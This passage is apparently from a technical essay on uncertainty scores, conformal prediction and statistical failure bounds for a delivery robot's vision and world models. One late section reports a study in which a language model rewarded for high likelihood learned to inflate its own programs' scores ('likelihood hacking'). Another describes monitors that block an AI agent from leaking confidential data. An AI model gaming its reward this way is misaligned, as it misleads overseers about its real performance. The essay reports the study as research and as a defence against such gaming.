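| Fine-tuning data and an assumed 1,000 for pretraining: 1,002 | 0.009 |

A builder who counts only the fine-tuning data gets eight times the correct variance. The error is far larger in a network with billions of weights, because a few thousand photographs leave the loss flat in most directions, and the formula gives infinite variance for any output that depends on those directions. To prevent this, practitioners add an assumed curvature, called a prior, for every weight. For images unlike those used in fine-tuning, the uncertainty score then mostly reflects the prior. If the assumed curvature is too large, as in the last row, the score shows low uncertainty even for things the model never learned.

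A developer could solve this by publishing the pretraining curvature, in the same kind of file that would let outsiders calculate leverage. The score would then reflect all the data, but it would still miss errors that come from the form of the model. When the true relationship is y = x², a million measurements reduce the variance at x = 10 to almost nothing, but the prediction is still wrong by 74. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make this criticism of Laplace approximations and other methods that cover only the possible weights of one fixed architecture. They add that methods that stay near a single trained solution provide less diversity than separate training runs.

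### Signals from a single model

Many commercial models are available only as a paid service, without weights or curvature. Some scores need only the outputs.

An old idea is to distrust images to which a generative model assigns a low likelihood. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that this can fail badly. Models they had trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. Le Lan and Dinh use their argument about coordinates to explain why even a perfect density can mislead in this way.

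The robot's model computes probabilities for its answers, not a likelihood for images. A common baseline flags an input when the most probable answer has a low probability. But for the foggy image, the answer "no person" has a probability of 99.6 per cent, so the baseline would not flag the image.

Semantic entropy estimates the uncertainty of models that answer in words. The user asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. If ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is zero, and if five mean one thing and five another, it is 1 bit. The method assumes that correct answers converge on one meaning while wrong answers vary.

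*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* describes a case where this assumption failed for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model wrote three programs that looked different but behaved identically, and all three left the last element out of a count of steps. The semantic entropy was therefore as low as for a correct answer. Adding other models to the sample can recover some of the missing uncertainty if they make different mistakes. For the robot's yes-or-no question, semantic entropy adds nothing to the probability of 0.4 per cent, because it is calculated from that probability alone and comes to about 0.04 bits.

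The builder could also ask the model how confident it is, but the stated confidence comes from the same internal representation as the answer. If that representation is nearly the same for the person in fog as for an empty street, the stated confidence will be nearly the same too.

If the weights are available, one can instead examine the internal representation for signs that the input is unusual. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes another network's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If x is the internal state, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and Dz is the state that the autoencoder reconstructs from these features, their score is

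F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ).

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of that data on which feature i is active. The score is high if the dictionary reconstructs the state poorly or needs rare features to reconstruct it well.

Their main experiment avoids the usual uncertainty about what a language model was trained on. They trained a model with 25 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos. They then added typos to a chosen share of the words in other stories from the collection, one per word, so the typos were unfamiliar to the model.

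With a typo in every word, nearly 30 per cent more features became active in the model's sixth layer. The score changed less, with its average rising about 8 per cent, from 527.9 for clean text to 568.7 when half of the words had typos. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of the clean training data, so a threshold would have missed many of these texts or rejected many clean ones.

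The score was also almost uncorrelated (less than 0.09) with two standard alternatives, the entropy of the model's predictions and a measure of distance from its usual internal states. The robot's builder could therefore get a quite different set D by choosing a different score.

Suresh and colleagues then put typos into the questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. With typos in only 5 per cent of the words, three models did markedly worse:

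| Model | Correct without typos (%) | Correct with typos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3 | 86.5 |

Stronger models have since replaced all three. Most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos, but its accuracy still fell. So even if a model correctly reports that an input is odd, its answer may still be wrong.

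Suresh and colleagues treat questions with typos as out of distribution, which is doubtful for models trained on web text, since web text is full of typos. Typos did increase the number of active features in Llama. But the autoencoder used to identify those features came from another group, which had trained it on chatbot conversations, not on Llama's pretraining data, so its features and their usual frequencies describe those conversations.

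This makes the method more practical for the robot's builder, who could train an autoencoder on the internal states that the company's own street photographs produce. The score would then show how unusual an image is compared with those photographs, and the builder wouldn't need the pretraining data. But the score can't detect the person in fog if the image produces the same internal state as an empty street.

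### Learned simulators over many steps

A simulator predicts many steps into the future, making each prediction from the previous one. Errors can accumulate, so a useful uncertainty score should rise as the prediction error grows.

*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents C3, a method that trains a video model to estimate its own accuracy. The model predicts what a camera will show as a robot arm carries out a series of actions. For each small part of its internal representation of each frame, it also outputs the probability q that the prediction is accurate within a chosen tolerance. One version trains q with the Brier score, (q − y)², as the loss, where y is 1 if the prediction was accurate and 0 if not.

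The average Brier score is lowest when q equals the true frequency. If 70 per cent of predictions of a certain kind are accurate, always answering 0.7 gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while always answering 1 gives 0.30.

Mei and colleagues trained models on Bridge and DROID, two public collections of robot recordings, and tested them on other recordings from the same collections, 110 from Bridge and 83 from DROID. To measure calibration, they sorted predictions into bins by confidence, compared each bin's average confidence with its share of accurate predictions, and averaged the gaps. On DROID the average gap was 7.3 percentage points.

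Mei and colleagues also made 50 new recordings in a toy kitchen under conditions noticeably different from those in Bridge. They added strange background objects, coloured light, clutter and new objects to grasp, and attached items such as towels and soft toys to the gripper. The average gap was 10.0 percentage points, and the largest in any bin was 17.1. That is a good result for such a change of conditions, but they note that the theoretical guarantee applies only within the training distribution.

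Even good calibration is weak evidence about individual predictions. On Bridge, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for a version with a fixed tolerance and −0.17 for a version with an adjustable one. A constant answer can also be perfectly calibrated. If a person is within five metres in 0.4 per cent of all decisions, a network that outputs 0.4 per cent for every image has no calibration error, even though the robot using it never brakes.

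In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use uncertainty to control a robot. A safety filter overrides a proposed action if a world model predicts that the action would lead to an unavoidable failure. Their world model compresses each camera image into a latent state, a compact numerical summary, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.

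A simulated car that must avoid two areas illustrates the danger. The training data never showed the car entering one of these areas. When the world model had to predict what would happen if the car entered it, the predicted images showed the car jumping out of the area to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive in.

Seo and colleagues train an ensemble to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement among its members as a failure, just like a collision. A safety filter then works out which states to avoid to prevent both kinds of failure. They tested it on three camera-based tasks, in simulation and with a real robot arm. One task was the game Jenga, in which the tower can fall in many ways that the training data don't include. They report that the filter prevented failures despite this limited coverage.

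Seo and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction, a calibration method, on recordings held back from the world model's own dataset. This guarantees that a transition like those in the dataset stays below the threshold with at least a chosen probability, which limits false alarms. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar transition, and even a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. They had little alternative, because they had no labelled examples of what the dataset lacks.

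Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested in *Biased Dreams* whether disagreement within such an ensemble tracks prediction error over many steps. They trained widely used latent world models on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, with five training runs per task. They measured uncertainty with an ensemble of five predictors. For each run, they chose ten starting states with low uncertainty and ten with high, had the world model predict 50 steps from each, and carried out the same actions in the simulator for comparison.

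The error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. The uncertainty stayed low throughout for the familiar ones, and for the unfamiliar ones it started high but quickly fell to the same level. Berger and colleagues explain this by a drift of the predicted latent states towards ones that are well represented in the training data, where the ensemble members agree even though the prediction no longer matches the real situation. They describe their pictures of the drift as observations rather than definitive findings. By contrast, a model that predicts body positions directly, without a latent state, became unstable and its uncertainty rose.

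A simulator for the delivery robot could fail in the same way if it started from a foggy street with a strange shape and drifted to an ordinary empty street. The builder could record the highest uncertainty along the way instead of the latest. This would flag the unfamiliar starting states in the experiment, but not the familiar ones, where the error grew without warning. The experiment also can't show how often an ensemble fails to flag an unfamiliar starting state, because Berger and colleagues used the ensemble to choose those states.

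When the world model received a new observation at every step, its predictions starting from familiar states stayed accurate, and those starting from unfamiliar states improved. This is encouraging for braking, because the robot needs only three half-second steps to stop. Planning a route requires predicting much further ahead, and the robot can't observe the future street.

The ensemble can also fail on a single step. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. With the filter by Seo and colleagues, the car crashed because the uncertainty stayed below the threshold until the collision and was no higher inside the zone than outside. The car's positions and actions were ordinary and only their consequences had changed, so the ensemble's members, trained on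 the old consequences, still made similar predictions.

Cao and Bansal propose measuring the error instead of predicting it. Their filter compares the latent state the world model predicted with the one it infers from the next camera image. It then uses recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction, and bases its decision on the most dangerous latent state within that radius. In the slippery zone, the measured error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time.

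They also compared four filters in 480 runs with a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. When the arm threw the tomato with unusual force, their filter and the one by Seo and colleagues both prevented many failures. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as theirs. Late images look normal, which may be why the ensemble's disagreement stayed low.

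However, in a simulated task with disturbed timing and delayed images, the filter by Seo and colleagues had the lowest failure rate, although it often stalled and left the task unfinished.

Cao and Bansal say their method provides no formal safety guarantee. They do prove an upper bound on how often the error exceeds the distance the filter allows for, assuming that new runs resemble the calibration runs. With the settings of the tomato experiment, the bound is 45 per cent of steps plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds with a probability of at least 75 per cent.

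The method also detects an error only after the world model has made it, and only if the camera and the encoder (which turns images into latent states) pick up what the model got wrong. If the encoder misses the person in fog, the predicted and the inferred state both describe an empty street, so the measured error is small.

A simulator also needs the right aleatoric uncertainty, because a verifier may use the simulator to estimate how often something dangerous happens. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six video models on nine scenes with known outcome probabilities, such as a die, a roulette wheel and a person who reaches a symmetrical junction. Each model generated 32 videos per scene from the same image and prompt. A vision-language model read the outcome from the final frame and agreed with human readers on 93.8 per cent of a sample of 162 videos.

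Of the 54 combinations of model and scene, 44 produced enough usable videos for a test. In 28 of these, the outcomes differed significantly from the correct probabilities. All 32 of Veo 3.1's dice landed on the same face. All 32 of its walkers turned the same way at the junction, while Runway Gen-4.5's walkers split 17 to 15. The other 16 combinations may also be miscalibrated, because 32 videos can reveal only large deviations.

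Suppose a verifier used such a simulator to estimate how often pedestrians at a junction turn into the robot's path, and the true probability was one half. If all 32 simulated pedestrians turned the other way, the estimate would be zero, even though each video could look entirely realistic.

It matters which of these world models learned from known data, because secrecy can't explain a failure when the experimenters had the whole training set:

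| Study | Training data of the world model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Public robot recordings, with an encoder from the pretrained model Stable Video Diffusion | Calibration guarantee only within the training distribution |
| Seo and colleagues | A fixed set of recorded robot runs | No bound on missed hazards |
| Berger and colleagues | Runs that the agents collected in simulation | Uncertainty falls or stays low while the error grows |
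| Cao and Bansal | Their own recordings, simulated and real | The ensemble's uncertainty stays low when the dynamics change |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | Not open to inspection for several commercial models | Outcomes concentrated on too few possibilities |

The ensembles in the experiments by Berger and colleagues and by Cao and Bansal would therefore have failed even if the training data had been fully disclosed. For the commercial video models, unrepresentative training videos may be part of the cause, but Sadeghi and colleagues found that a sampling setting also matters. In the one model that let them change how closely a video follows its prompt, following it less closely gave more varied outcomes but fewer usable videos.

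### What a score needs before it can enter a proof

A verifier can work with D, the set of images that the score accepts, but it needs a bound on

P(error and u(x) ≤ c),

the probability that the robot wrongly drives on and the score gives no warning. As before, the bound has to hold at every decision, and a low average over all kinds of weather would not be enough.

Suppose the network alone errs in one decision in a thousand, and the score flags 99 per cent of these errors. One decision in 100,000 is then still an unflagged error, which is about sixty times too many for a 99 per cent guarantee over an eight-hour shift. To meet the guarantee, the score could miss only one in about 5,900 errors. It must also raise few false alarms. If it flagged 5 per cent of harmless images, the robot would brake every ten seconds on average.

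Calibration errors, correlations, and the number of failures that a filter prevented in an experiment can't be converted into this bound. No general theorem provides it either, because no method can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs without assumptions about the data.

Planning makes the requirement stricter, because a planner searches through many possibilities. If the score is wrongly low for one dangerous plan in a thousand, about ten will pass when the planner evaluates 10,000 dangerous plans. The planner then favors the plans with the highest predicted reward, and in Berger and colleagues' experiments the world model systematically overestimated rewards when it predicted many steps without new observations. An error rate measured on randomly chosen plans therefore doesn't apply to the plan that the planner selects.

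For the robot's braking decision, the builder can measure the bound directly with labelled images. If the builder checked 17.6 million independent decisions and found no error without a warning, the rate of such errors would be below 0.00000017 with 95 per cent confidence. A network without any score would need the same number of error-free decisions, so a good score doesn't reduce the number of labelled images the builder has to collect. It does make the robot more likely to pass the test.

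## Guarantees that do not mention the training data

The robot's builder can test the vision-language model without the developer's help. As long as nobody changes the weights after training, the model is a fixed function that turns images into probabilities. The builder can label images from a sample of the situations the robot will meet, count the model's failures on them and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. This calculation requires no assumptions about the training data, even though they shaped the function.

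### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose the network fails in a share p of all trials, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The usual bound is the value of p at which a test without failures would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

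The 95 per cent confidence means that if the true failure rate were above 0.1 per cent, fewer than one test in twenty would find no failures. The chance that a particular network that passed has a failure rate that low also depends on how common such networks were before testing, so it may not be 95 per cent. The bound applies only to the average failure rate over the kinds of situation the trials came from.

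*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also covers tests with failures. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound on the failure rate from 0.10 to 0.16 per cent. A builder who keeps testing new networks until one passes loses the guarantee. If 20 networks each have a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and each gets its own 3,000 trials, the chance that at least one passes with no failures is 64 per cent.

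The builder also has to decide what counts as a trial. An encounter is a better unit than an image, because twenty images of the same person standing in front of the camera are not independent. An encounter starts when somebody comes within five metres, and it fails if the robot would still be moving when it touched them. If the robot has 200 encounters in a shift, a 99 per cent guarantee for the shift needs a failure rate of at most 0.005 per cent per encounter, and showing this takes about 60,000 encounters without a failure. Ten robots, each with an attendant who can stop it, could collect them in thirty days. Bounding each decision separately would take far more trials, 17.6 million decisions, partly because a single missed frame would then count as a failure.

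However, 60,000 encounters in thirty days are not independent either, because encounters on the same day share the same weather. If the light causes the network to fail on one day in a hundred, a thirty-day test has a 74 per cent chance of missing every such day. The builder should spread the test over a year and treat the number of different days as a limit on what can be concluded from it.

### Choosing the threshold by conformal prediction

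The zero-failure bound tests a rule that the builder has already fixed, such as braking at 1 per cent. Split conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose the rule. It needs a score that is high when the network fits the right answer badly, for instance 1 minus the probability that the network gives to that answer. With 500 examples and an allowed error of 5 per cent, the procedure is as follows:

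1. Calculate the score of the right answer for each of the 500 examples, none of which anyone used for training. This is the calibration set.
2. Multiply 501 by 0.95 and round up, which gives 476. The 476th smallest score is the threshold.
3. For a new image, keep every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

The resulting set of answers contains the right one with probability at least 95 per cent. The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 476 with probability 476/501, or about 0.9501. Ties can only increase this probability.

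The 95 per cent coverage is an average over both the calibration set and the new image. A builder has only one calibration set, and the coverage it gives typically differs from 95 per cent by about one percentage point. An unlucky builder might get 93 per cent without knowing it.

The robot's builder should calibrate only on images that show a person within five metres. If the builder used all images and only 4 per cent showed such a person, the answer "no person" would be right 96 per cent of the time, and a robot that never braked would satisfy the guarantee. With 500 images that do show a person, the 476th smallest score belongs to the image with the 25th lowest probability of a person. If that probability is 0.3 per cent, the robot brakes whenever the probability of a person is at least 0.3 per cent, instead of 1 per cent, and it will brake for at least 95 per cent of people.

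Missing one person in twenty is still unacceptable. To miss only one in a thousand on average, the builder needs at least 999 examples and must set the threshold at the lowest probability among them. With 3,000 examples, the same choice of threshold gives a miss rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by the same formula as the zero-failure bound. Setting the threshold this way may cause more false alarms. If the network gave one of those 3,000 people a probability of 0.001 per cent, that would become the threshold, and the robot might have to brake for almost anything.

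### Inside a declared operating domain

Both guarantees cover only conditions like those in which the builder collected the examples. The builder therefore declares an operating domain, such as the pavements of one town in clear, dry daylight, and collects the examples at random times and places within it. The robot operates only in that domain, so it stays at the depot in fog.

In March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published a concept paper on machine learning that covers the reuse of models trained by others. The paper is not binding, but it indicates what the agency may require. Under its guidance, a company reusing a trained model should compare the conditions the supplier designed it for with the new ones, check that its functions suit the task, and prepare to deactivate any that the company doesn't need. The last step is hard to interpret for a vision-language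 model, because the same weights serve every task. The builder could have the robot always send the model the same question and use only the probabilities of two answers.

The company also has to supply its own test data, which should cover the whole operating domain. EASA wants performance measured for all pairs of the domain's parameters. If this means every pair of values, a domain with ten parameters of four values each has 720 pairs to cover, compared with more than a million full combinations. Such a test would include the hand-cranked device at dusk, if the domain lists both, but it could miss the device at dusk on a steep street. A system that EASA has approved for one airport may need approval again for another, and the robot's builder could apply the same rule to towns.

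EASA also has several objectives about how the supplier trained the model. It gives credit for the supplier's documentation, but where the documentation is insufficient, the objectives apply as usual. A company that has only an EU training summary could hardly meet them. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also says that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". That is wrong as a description of a fixed function, because the builder can measure its outputs without knowing its history, although knowing the training data would help the builder plan the tests.

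In June 2026 EASA published a proposed new issue of its guidance, open for comment until 12 August. According to the personal essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposal allows off-the-shelf models such as large language models but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a method for defining operating domains because EASA's guidance offers none.

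### Test examples that the model has already seen

Some of the public photographs that the builder uses to test the model may also be in its training data. The model could then do better on the test than in deployment, and calibration and deployment examples would no longer be exchangeable. The builder would have to know the training set to check for this overlap, but the training set is unknown.

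From August 2024, AI companies widely used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, to report progress. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, later found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that others stop relying on the benchmark.

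A network can be much more likely to pass a test if some of the test images were in its training set. Suppose it fails on 0.2 per cent of new images but never on images from its training set. It has about a 0.25 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 new images without a failure. If 2,000 of the 3,000 images come from its training set instead, the chance rises to 13.5 per cent.

OpenAI's audit also found errors in the answers. It examined the 27.6 per cent of problems that models often failed to solve, and in at least 59.4 per cent of these, the tests rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so nobody could have learned much from the difference between scores of 85 and 95 per cent. The robot's builder is trying to measure a much smaller quantity, a failure rate of 0.005 per cent. If the image labellers overlook one person in a hundred, a count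 of zero failures is no evidence for a rate that low.

The builder can avoid contamination by collecting the examples after the developer has fixed the weights, because those images cannot have been in the training set. If the builder also collects them in the same way the robot will encounter its inputs, they are exchangeable with the deployment inputs, whatever the model was trained on. Even if the developer had trained on thousands of photographs of the same streets, the streets would be easier for the model by the same amount in the test and in deployment.

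The remedy works only if the weights stay fixed. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may replace it without notice and may train the next version on images the builder sent during the test. The builder should run its own copy and collect a new sample for every version. The builder also has to repeat the test from time to time, because a new kind of scooter can appear on the pavement even if the model hasn't changed.

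### A planner that looks for mistakes

The robot's planner can also make the network fail more often in deployment than in calibration. Suppose the builder tests the network on 1,000 randomly chosen stretches of pavement. There are people on 900 of them, and the network misses the people on one, so the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. The other 100 are empty. In deployment, the planner prefers stretches that look empty because the robot can go faster there. It chooses among the 101 that look empty, one of which has people on it, so the failure rate is about 1 per cent. If that stretch is also the shortest way to the customer, the planner will choose it every time.

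No new kind of image has appeared, and the network gives the same answers as before. The planner has changed only how often the robot relies on each answer.

The best remedy is to test the whole system, with the planner choosing the routes, and to count failures only on those routes. The planner then selects routes the same way in calibration as in deployment. However, the result applies only to one fixed version of the planner, because a planner that learns during deployment changes the distribution of routes again.

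If the planner can choose only from a fixed list, the builder can instead test every option separately. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent on every one of 200 routes, the builder needs about 8,300 trials without a failure on each route, or 1.7 million in total. The planner may then pick any of the routes, but it must not also choose the time of day or the weather.

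Attackers present the same difficulty. Solko-Breslin and colleagues measure the failure rates of software tools on a representative data set, but assume that an attacker cannot influence when the tools fail. They justify this assumption for cases where the inputs come from trusted sources or the tool is robust to tampering, and leave others to validate it. A robot on a public street would have to rely on the tool's robustness, because its images do not come from a trusted source.

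### Rare groups

Every bound so far limits an average. Suppose the network always misses people on hand-cranked devices, even on clear days, and never misses anyone else. The table shows how likely it would be to get through 60,000 encounters without a failure, and how often a fleet of 100 robots with 20,000 encounters a day would meet such a person:

| Share of encounters | Chance of passing the test | The fleet meets one |
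|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | twice a day |
| 1 in 50,000 | 30% | every two and a half days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 55% | every five days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 94% | every fifty days |

A network that fails everyone in a group that makes up one in 100,000 people would therefore pass more often than not. The guarantee for an average shift would be true but worthless to the people in that group. The builder can't exclude these people from the operating domain, as it could exclude fog, because anyone may use a public pavement.

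A separate test for the group solves this. The builder could pay users of such devices to approach the robot, in different places and lighting, until there had been 3,000 trials without a failure. The bound of 0.1 per cent would then apply to these users, however rare they are on the street, as long as the staged encounters resemble real ones. Conformal prediction can also use a separate calibration set and threshold for each group, but the robot would have to identify a person's group before recognising the person. Using the lowest threshold for everyone is safer.

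Such tests protect only the groups that somebody has listed. Without further assumptions, no guarantee can cover every kind of image, because most kinds occur in the calibration set once or never. The builder can extend the list by looking for things that are rare in public image collections, and can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge roughly how much is still missing.

### Verifying the worst case

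A different approach is to require less of the component. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found that formal verification, run-time monitoring and restrictions on a system's architecture each meet only some of the objectives for certifying machine learning.

 Builders therefore combine such methods, and each relies on the network in a different way.

The verifier can replace the network's single probability with a range and check the worst case within it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues do this for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other software. A monitor examines each action before the agent takes it. In their example, the agent may not send text to an outside service if the text depends on a message with confidential information. A classifier gives one earlier message a 0.45 probability of being confidential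 and another a 0.25 probability. If the monitor applied a limit of 0.5 to each message separately, it would allow the action.

The relevant probability is that at least one of the two messages is confidential. It is 0.59 if they are independent, but nothing guarantees independence. It is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 if they are never confidential together, and 0.45 if the second is confidential only when the first is. A sound monitor has to use 0.70, which is above the limit, so it blocks the action.

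The worst case is harder to find with more facts, because an exact calculation needs a variable for every combination of true and false, which is more than a billion for 30 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that the result is never below the true worst case, but it can be above it, so the monitor sometimes blocks a harmless action.

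For the robot, adding a second network does not by itself improve the bound this method gives. If each network misses at most 0.1 per cent of people, in the worst case they miss the same people, so the bound remains 0.1 per cent. To improve it, the builder has to measure how often both networks miss the same person, for instance by testing them together.

The method still assumes that the ranges are right, and they come from the same kind of test as before. If the network's output was below 1 per cent on 3,000 independent occasions and nobody was present on any of them, the builder can replace such outputs with a range from 0 to 0.1 per cent. That range is correct on average over such occasions but wrong for the rare image that does contain a person.

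### Programs that people can read

If a foundation model only writes the world model, as a program that people then audit and test, its training data matter much less. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated worlds with simple written rules, such as a hospital queue. A language model turned the rules into a program. Their software accepted the program only if it had the required form and ran without breaking any declared invariant (a condition that must always hold). A second language model could also criticise the program.

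On three worlds where a correct program was available for comparison, the accepted programs predicted all 20 steps exactly in 24 of 24 runs. They also answered every test question correctly when the values were ten times outside the usual range. A language model that predicted each step directly never got a whole run exactly right, and a small neural network trained on 10,000 steps got none of the out-of-range questions right. This is a company's evaluation of its own framework, and 24 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. But the explanation for the difference is convincing, because a correct rule applies to any number, while errors in step-by-step predictions accumulate.

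However, a program can pass the checks and still be wrong. With a weak language model of 3 billion parameters, the software accepted every program, although none was right in all its branches. The robot's physics could fail in the same way if a generated program omitted the half-second delay before the robot brakes. For a person approaching from five metres, the program would predict that the robot stops with 2.5 metres to spare instead of one. It would break no obvious invariant, since speeds would stay within their limits and nothing would pass through a wall. An engineer reading it would probably notice the missing delay, which is why the audit is necessary.

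Training a model to write better programs can make matters worse. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, rewarded a small language model for writing probabilistic programs that gave observed data a high likelihood. The programs calculated that likelihood themselves, and in both training runs the model learned within a few steps to inflate it without describing the data any better.

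The data in this experiment were three values, each 0 or 1, so there were eight possible results. An honest program gives them probabilities that add up to 1:

Z(000) + Z(001) + … + Z(111) = 1.

A program that models three fair coin flips gives each of the eight results a probability of 1/8. If the program multiplies its score by 10, each result gets 1.25 and the total is 10. Its reported fit is then better than that of any program whose total is 1, whatever the data. Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking as any case where this total does not equal 1, with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. A program can also hack its likelihood by counting the same observation twice.

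The instruction that multiplies the score is the *factor* construct of probabilistic programs, which has legitimate uses when the author is trustworthy. The experiment's prompt listed such constructs among those the model could use, which made the exploit easier to find. Karwowski and colleagues prove that programs in a restricted language cannot hack the likelihood. Their checker for a common programming language rejected all 20 exploit examples they had collected and accepted an honest program.

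The restriction guarantees that a program defines a proper probability distribution, but the distribution can still be wrong. For example, a program that treats a loaded coin as fair also assigns probabilities that add up to 1. This design therefore still depends on the rules being right, the tests covering the cases that matter, and the auditor understanding the program. It also leaves out perception. Schwoebel and colleagues restrict their method to worlds whose state is a list of named variables, such as counts and positions, and treat extracting those variables from pixels as a separate problem. Nobody can write readable rules that turn a camera image into "a person is within five metres", so the robot still needs the network for that.

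### Checks while the robot runs

The robot can also compare what happens with what its world model predicted. The filter by Cao and Bansal does this, but it measures errors from the next camera image, so it misses whatever the camera's network misses. A separate sensor avoids this problem. Suppose the network misses an obstacle in fog, and the world model therefore predicts an empty street. If an ultrasonic range sensor, which works in fog, detects something three metres ahead, the prediction was wrong, and the robot brakes without having to recognise the obstacle.

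The alarm has to come early enough for the robot to stop. If the sensor detects a parked device at three metres just after the robot has made a decision, the robot stops two metres short of it. But if a person is approaching at 2 metres per second, they touch the robot about one second later, while it is still moving at 0.45 metres per second. For a walking person, the sensor needs a range of at least four metres, which the verifier can calculate without knowing anything about the network. The proof then depends on the sensor's failure rate, the person's top speed and the brakes. An engineer can measure all of these, although the tests would have to include soft clothing, which reflects ultrasound badly.

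In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) present another monitor, which uses a robot's most recent camera images to estimate the probability that the robot will stay safe over the next steps. They calibrated the probabilities with conformal prediction and tested the monitor on two simulated tasks and on small real racing cars. Predicting future images and then judging their safety worked better over long periods than predicting safety directly.

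Because conditions change, their system also adjusts its safety judgement during operation, without labels, by making its answers more decisive. They report that this greatly reduces false positives. However, the adjustments change the calibrated function, so a bound measured beforehand applies only if a proof also covers them. More decisive answers can also be wrong, and the robot cannot detect these errors without labels.

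A monitor can also test whether the original guarantee still holds. EASA's conference paper lists changes in the data and declining performance among what an operator should detect after deployment. Suppose the builder has established that the camera's network misses at most 0.1 per cent of people, but in the next 3,000 encounters the range sensor detects ten people whom the network missed. At a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, ten or more misses would occur in only about one in 900 such periods, so the builder should stop the fleet and look for the cause. The count includes only people whom the range sensor detects, and each of them has already been close to a robot that had not recognised them.
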